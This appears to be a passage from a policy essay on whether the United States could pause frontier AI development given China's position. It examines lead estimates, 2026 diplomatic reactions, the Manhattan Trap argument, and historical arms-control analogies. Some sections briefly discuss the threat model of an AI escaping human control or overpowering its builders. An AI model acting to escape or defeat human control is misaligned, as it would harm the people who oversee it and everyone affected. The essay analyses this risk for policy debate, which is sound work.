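A state that halts its own developers while other countries continue still removes far more danger than a single company that stops. In the earlier example, five developers each carry a separate risk of 5 per cent. If four of them are American and one of those four stops, the total risk falls from 22.6 per cent to 18.5. If the US government stops all four, it falls to 5. The futility claim is stronger if the first powerful system decides the outcome for everyone, because a Chinese developer could still build that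 system and an American halt would only gain time.

States also have fears that companies do not. A country may worry that its rival's AI will work exactly as intended and that the rival will use it for coercion or conquest. But a government also has more ways than a company to influence what its rival does, because it can restrict exports, sign treaties and trade concessions.

### How far behind China is

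Amodei writes in his November essay that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei doesn't explain how he measured this lead.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will be three to six months behind. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told CNBC that China could catch up with American developers as soon as 2026, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The article reports that he also said China was winning the AI race with downloadable models, whose weights anyone can copy and run. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Hugging Face hosts downloadable models, so neither is a neutral source.

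Comparisons of released models miss whatever developers in either country have not released. A model can also score well on general benchmarks but be weaker at hacking or research, which matter more to the risk of catastrophe. A government considering a pause needs to know how long Chinese developers would take to build a dangerous system, and nobody has measured that.

### How long the United States could pause

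Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and China keeps working at its present speed. American developers could halt for nine months before China caught up, or work at half speed for eighteen. With a three-month lead, they could halt for three months or work at half speed for six. All of these periods are far shorter than the many years of slowdown that the AI Futures Project considers necessary.

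However, China may slow down if part of its progress comes from copying. Suppose a dangerous system is a year's work beyond today's best American models. If the United States stops for good and China works at full speed, China needs 21 months to build it, so the halt delays the system by nine months. If Chinese developers slow to half speed once they catch up and have nobody left to copy, they need 33 months, and the delay grows to 21 months.

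Chips are China's clearest weakness. Chhabra (2025), then an Anthropic executive, told the US Senate that frontier AI requires energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about five times as much as China, while *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put the ratio at ten in late 2025. The AI Futures Project also tentatively estimates that export controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

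Given that shortfall, one might expect China to be further behind. Under Tadepalli's formula, a developer with five times its rival's research computing and equal labour would make software progress about twice as fast, so the rival would fall another six months behind every year.

In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that the gap is small because Chinese laboratories evade export controls and distill American models. It says the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both. China's Ministry of Commerce says the distillation charge has no basis in fact or law. The gap may also be small partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. If one American company has a fifth of America's computing power, a Chinese national project with all of China's could match it.

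Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it gains from restrictions on them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's papers on China to religious doctrine, held with more confidence than the facts support. But if Anthropic is right about distillation, its evidence also weakens the case against an American pause.

*America First* suggests measuring this directly by working out what share of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. If the share were large, the United States might achieve nearly as much by slowing down alone as through a global agreement, and much sooner. The post calls this speculation. It also considers having American laboratories delay releases while continuing their internal work, which would give foreign companies less to copy but would do little about a dangerous model inside an American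 laboratory.

### What Chinese officials said in 2026

When Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, the Chinese government was already in a dispute with Washington over AI. The day before, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had said that China always wanted AI to develop for good and firmly opposed attempts to smear the country, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a Chinese news report.

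Amodei's essay made things worse by combining a proposed slowdown with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. In a passage quoted by Global Times, he hoped such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, one of the experts the newspaper interviewed, said Amodei could not sensibly ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

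White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow its AI development. Guo added that "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Around the same time, Xi Jinping proposed a shared cloud platform on which the BRICS group of emerging economies could train models.

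Chinese officials did acknowledge some dangers. White also reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party and called for stronger protections. A party that fears losing control of information has its own reasons to dislike an AI that disobeys people, although Chen was talking more about cyberattacks and biased information than about a takeover by machines. The two governments have also agreed on at least one small safety measure. Amodei mentions in a footnote to his November essay that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

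China therefore refused to slow down on terms that would leave it behind. That is good evidence that its companies would keep working through the sort of slowdown Amodei proposed, but weaker evidence about a halt that bound both countries equally. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both aimed to contain China.

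President Trump, meanwhile, called the slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). On 13 September he said that whoever won AI would win. So Washington and Beijing each rejected the same proposal on the grounds that it would help the other. Some of this was posturing, but two governments would also talk this way if both were willing to stop and neither believed that the other was.

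A post on the AI Impacts blog asks why a mutual pause should be so hard to arrange. It points out that four of the people racing are company heads who say AI is a huge and imminent risk, and that they could talk to China's leader. Part of the answer, as the reaction to Amodei's essay shows, is that a proposal to stop together is much harder to get accepted when it comes with a proposal to keep the other side behind.

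### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

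The first reason applies the careful-developer argument to a country, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has measured the safety gap. The second would apply even if the Chinese were just as careful. Suppose an American system would carry an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 10 per cent, and that Chinese domination would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm, the expected harm would be 8 points from an American victory and 28 from a Chinese one (10 from the risk of catastrophe and 18 from the 90 per cent chance of domination without one). The fear of domination therefore accounts for 18 of the 20 points between them. A Chinese official who feared American domination as much could do the same calculation and conclude that China must win.

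Amodei wants an agreement with China eventually. He told CBS on 13 September that everyone should set a speed limit together in the long run, but that he did not know whether this was possible given the military advantages of being first. Any agreement would need strict verification, since China might gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States limited itself and China did not. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's second essay adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

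Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown that a small lead in AI brings military domination, because a country also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. He also notices a contradiction. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears advanced AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes it will obey the Chinese government. If the danger of losing control is as great as Amodei believes, China might not benefit from winning.

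Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could be dangerous in itself. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI with general human abilities, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Pausing early to seek a deal

The AI Futures Project would use the American lead differently. Lifland sets out its recommended sequence:

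1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens. Even then, go as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

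The group mainly aims to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland thinks Amodei expects to make the risks very small mostly through a domestic slowdown. If learning to build AI safely takes many years and the United States is only months ahead, a domestic slowdown can't be enough, and an agreement with China is necessary, however unlikely it looks.

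This plan does not assume that China would follow. The early pause is partly a way to find out, and the United States would lose some of its lead if China kept working. With a six-month lead, it could halt for three months and resume three months ahead. Learning whether China will negotiate might be worth that delay. But three months is very little time to write an agreement on inspecting data centres, and longer talks would eventually put the United States behind unless China at least froze its own work during them.

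The third step also requires someone to judge what Chinese leaders intend. An American president who wanted to resume could easily cite a hostile statement from Beijing as proof that the talks had failed. One too eager for a deal might overlook secret work. Irving saw the same difficulty in a company's conditional pause, but governments have intelligence agencies and can agree in advance on what an inspector must be allowed to see.

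For now, no president is willing to try the plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China.

### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons not to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against those who want the United States to race. The name refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar project for AI.

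Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that builds it first a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent and increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The second assumption is that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences.

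The first is war. If a government understands that its rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it has reason to attack the rival's data centres first. A racing country could avoid such an attack only if its rival did not see the danger, if it could keep a vast project secret, or if the rival believed it might win the race itself. In the last case, the race is close and victory is uncertain.

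Second, an AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. In theory, people are also most likely to lose control of an AI during the sudden jump in ability that would make it decisive. Racing increases this risk because it leaves less time for safety work.

The third danger is that if a country succeeds, the people controlling such an AI would have unprecedented power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive, so a country that raced to defend democracy might destroy it.

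A country would have to survive all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all would be about 51 per cent. A joint halt would then be the better choice if it were worth more than about half as much as a clean victory. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* gives a shorter version of the argument, in which the atomic bomb gave the United States great influence and then brought it close to destruction. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

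The argument works well against someone who says that superintelligence will be all-powerful abroad and easy to control at home. It works less well against someone who expects to overcome the dangers. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers would have an 86 per cent chance of avoiding them all, and might prefer those odds to sharing the future with a rival. Leaders may also care more about their own power than about democracy, in which case the third danger would appeal to them.

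Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful after 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence train their models on the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers, and sell those models throughout the economy. Inspectors could still count chips and look for very large training runs, but they would have to do it at the core of a commercial industry.

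### The German bomb, 1939–45

States have faced versions of this choice before. Many scientists joined the work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. German physicists had begun studying uranium for the army in 1939. But in 1942 German officials decided they could not finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest programme, aimed mainly at building a reactor. That year the US Army took over the American project and began a huge expansion.

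The Allies did not know that their rival had given up. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was doing any large-scale work, but the Americans wanted stronger proof. They got it in November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was at Los Alamos by then. Late in 1944 he heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and in December he left. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled that some of his colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, others because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. No other scientist is known to have left Los Alamos for the same reasons as Rotblat.

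Nobody matched his restraint, and it had almost no effect on the project. It caused him some trouble, since security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Germany's decision not to build a bomb does not count as restraint, because its officials thought a bomb impractical. But the Allies continued even after Germany had stopped trying, and tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

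The scientists were right to worry, given what they knew in 1941. A German bomb would have been a disaster, and they had no way to inspect a German laboratory. The danger for AI is that a project started out of fear of a rival can continue after the evidence for that fear is gone. Outsiders know much more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about Germany's uranium work, because Chinese companies publish their models. They know less about whether China's leaders are trying to build superintelligence, which is what an American government would most need to know before giving up on a deal.

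### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn and set off its last two bombs of the year in the first days of November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

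They had no treaty and no inspectors. Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but experts disagreed about whether instruments could distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. So each side could be fairly confident that the other had stopped its biggest tests, but could not see what the other was preparing. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

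At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for months while its diplomats negotiated, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

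So rivals did match the restraint, though only on the second attempt, and it lasted far longer than any AI lead. It put the United States at a disadvantage for several months, when the Soviet Union could run tests that American scientists were not ready to answer. This did not decide the Cold War because both countries already had enough weapons to deter an attack. In 1963, the same three powers signed the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

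Of the four cases, this one is the most like a pause in frontier training. It stopped one activity while weapons research continued, and scientists at Los Alamos even ran tiny nuclear experiments that released less energy than a pound of TNT. But seismographs can detect nuclear tests and not secret training runs, and a few months of hidden preparation could matter much more in AI than in nuclear weapons. If the leader is six months ahead and a rival secretly prepares for four months during the pause, most of the lead may be gone when the pause ends.

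### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. He did not make this conditional on other countries doing the same. The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972.

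The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. From 1973 a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work, which came to involve tens of thousands of people and weapons made from plague, anthrax and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

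The Soviet side was wrong about the Americans too. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command at Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed the United States was secretly continuing its program, and changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. By then Nixon's restraint had lasted for 22 years, but without inspections his rivals did not believe it.

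This is the best historical example for the many-revolvers objection, since the United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its own program. Yet it is hard to find anything the United States lost by stopping. American commanders had doubted that germs would be useful in battle, and nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. The United States also removed the danger of accidents in its own weapons laboratories and stopped developing cheap weapons that smaller states might copy. This was a case of separate guns, in which stopping helps even if the others continue.

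The Soviet biological weapons programme resembles what people fear from a secret AI project. Its laboratories could pass for civilian ones, and the other side missed most of it for nearly two decades. Large AI data centres are harder to hide than fermenters, but researchers looking for more efficient methods are no harder to hide. The comparison fails if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If Soviet germs could have disabled America's nuclear forces, Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons would now look reckless.

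### The nuclear cuts of autumn 1991

In August 1991 Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but it left the Soviet Union falling apart, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its ships. He also took bombers off alert and invited the Soviet Union to respond.

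Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. He promised similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises for Russia in January 1992. Together, the two sides withdrew many thousands of weapons. The exchange was much like the one Osgood had proposed almost thirty years earlier, though the first step was larger than he would have advised.

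Each side knew a good deal about the other. The Americans had told Gorbachev their plans in advance and could see that his government was losing control, and both leaders feared what might happen to warheads in a disintegrating country. But neither side could check that the other had kept every promise, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed all of its cuts.

The United States gave up little with its cuts. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so the United States no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and it kept its long-range missiles. By contrast, an AI company or country that stopped training would give up its newest and most valuable work.

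Bush and Gorbachev moved quickly because they feared losing control of weapons more than they feared each other. That is encouraging for AI, because Chinese and American leaders would have a similar reason to act together if both came to believe that neither could control a superintelligence. In September 2026 there was little sign that they shared this belief. Chen Yixin was warning about AI's danger to the Communist Party, while Trump was saying that such fears helped China.
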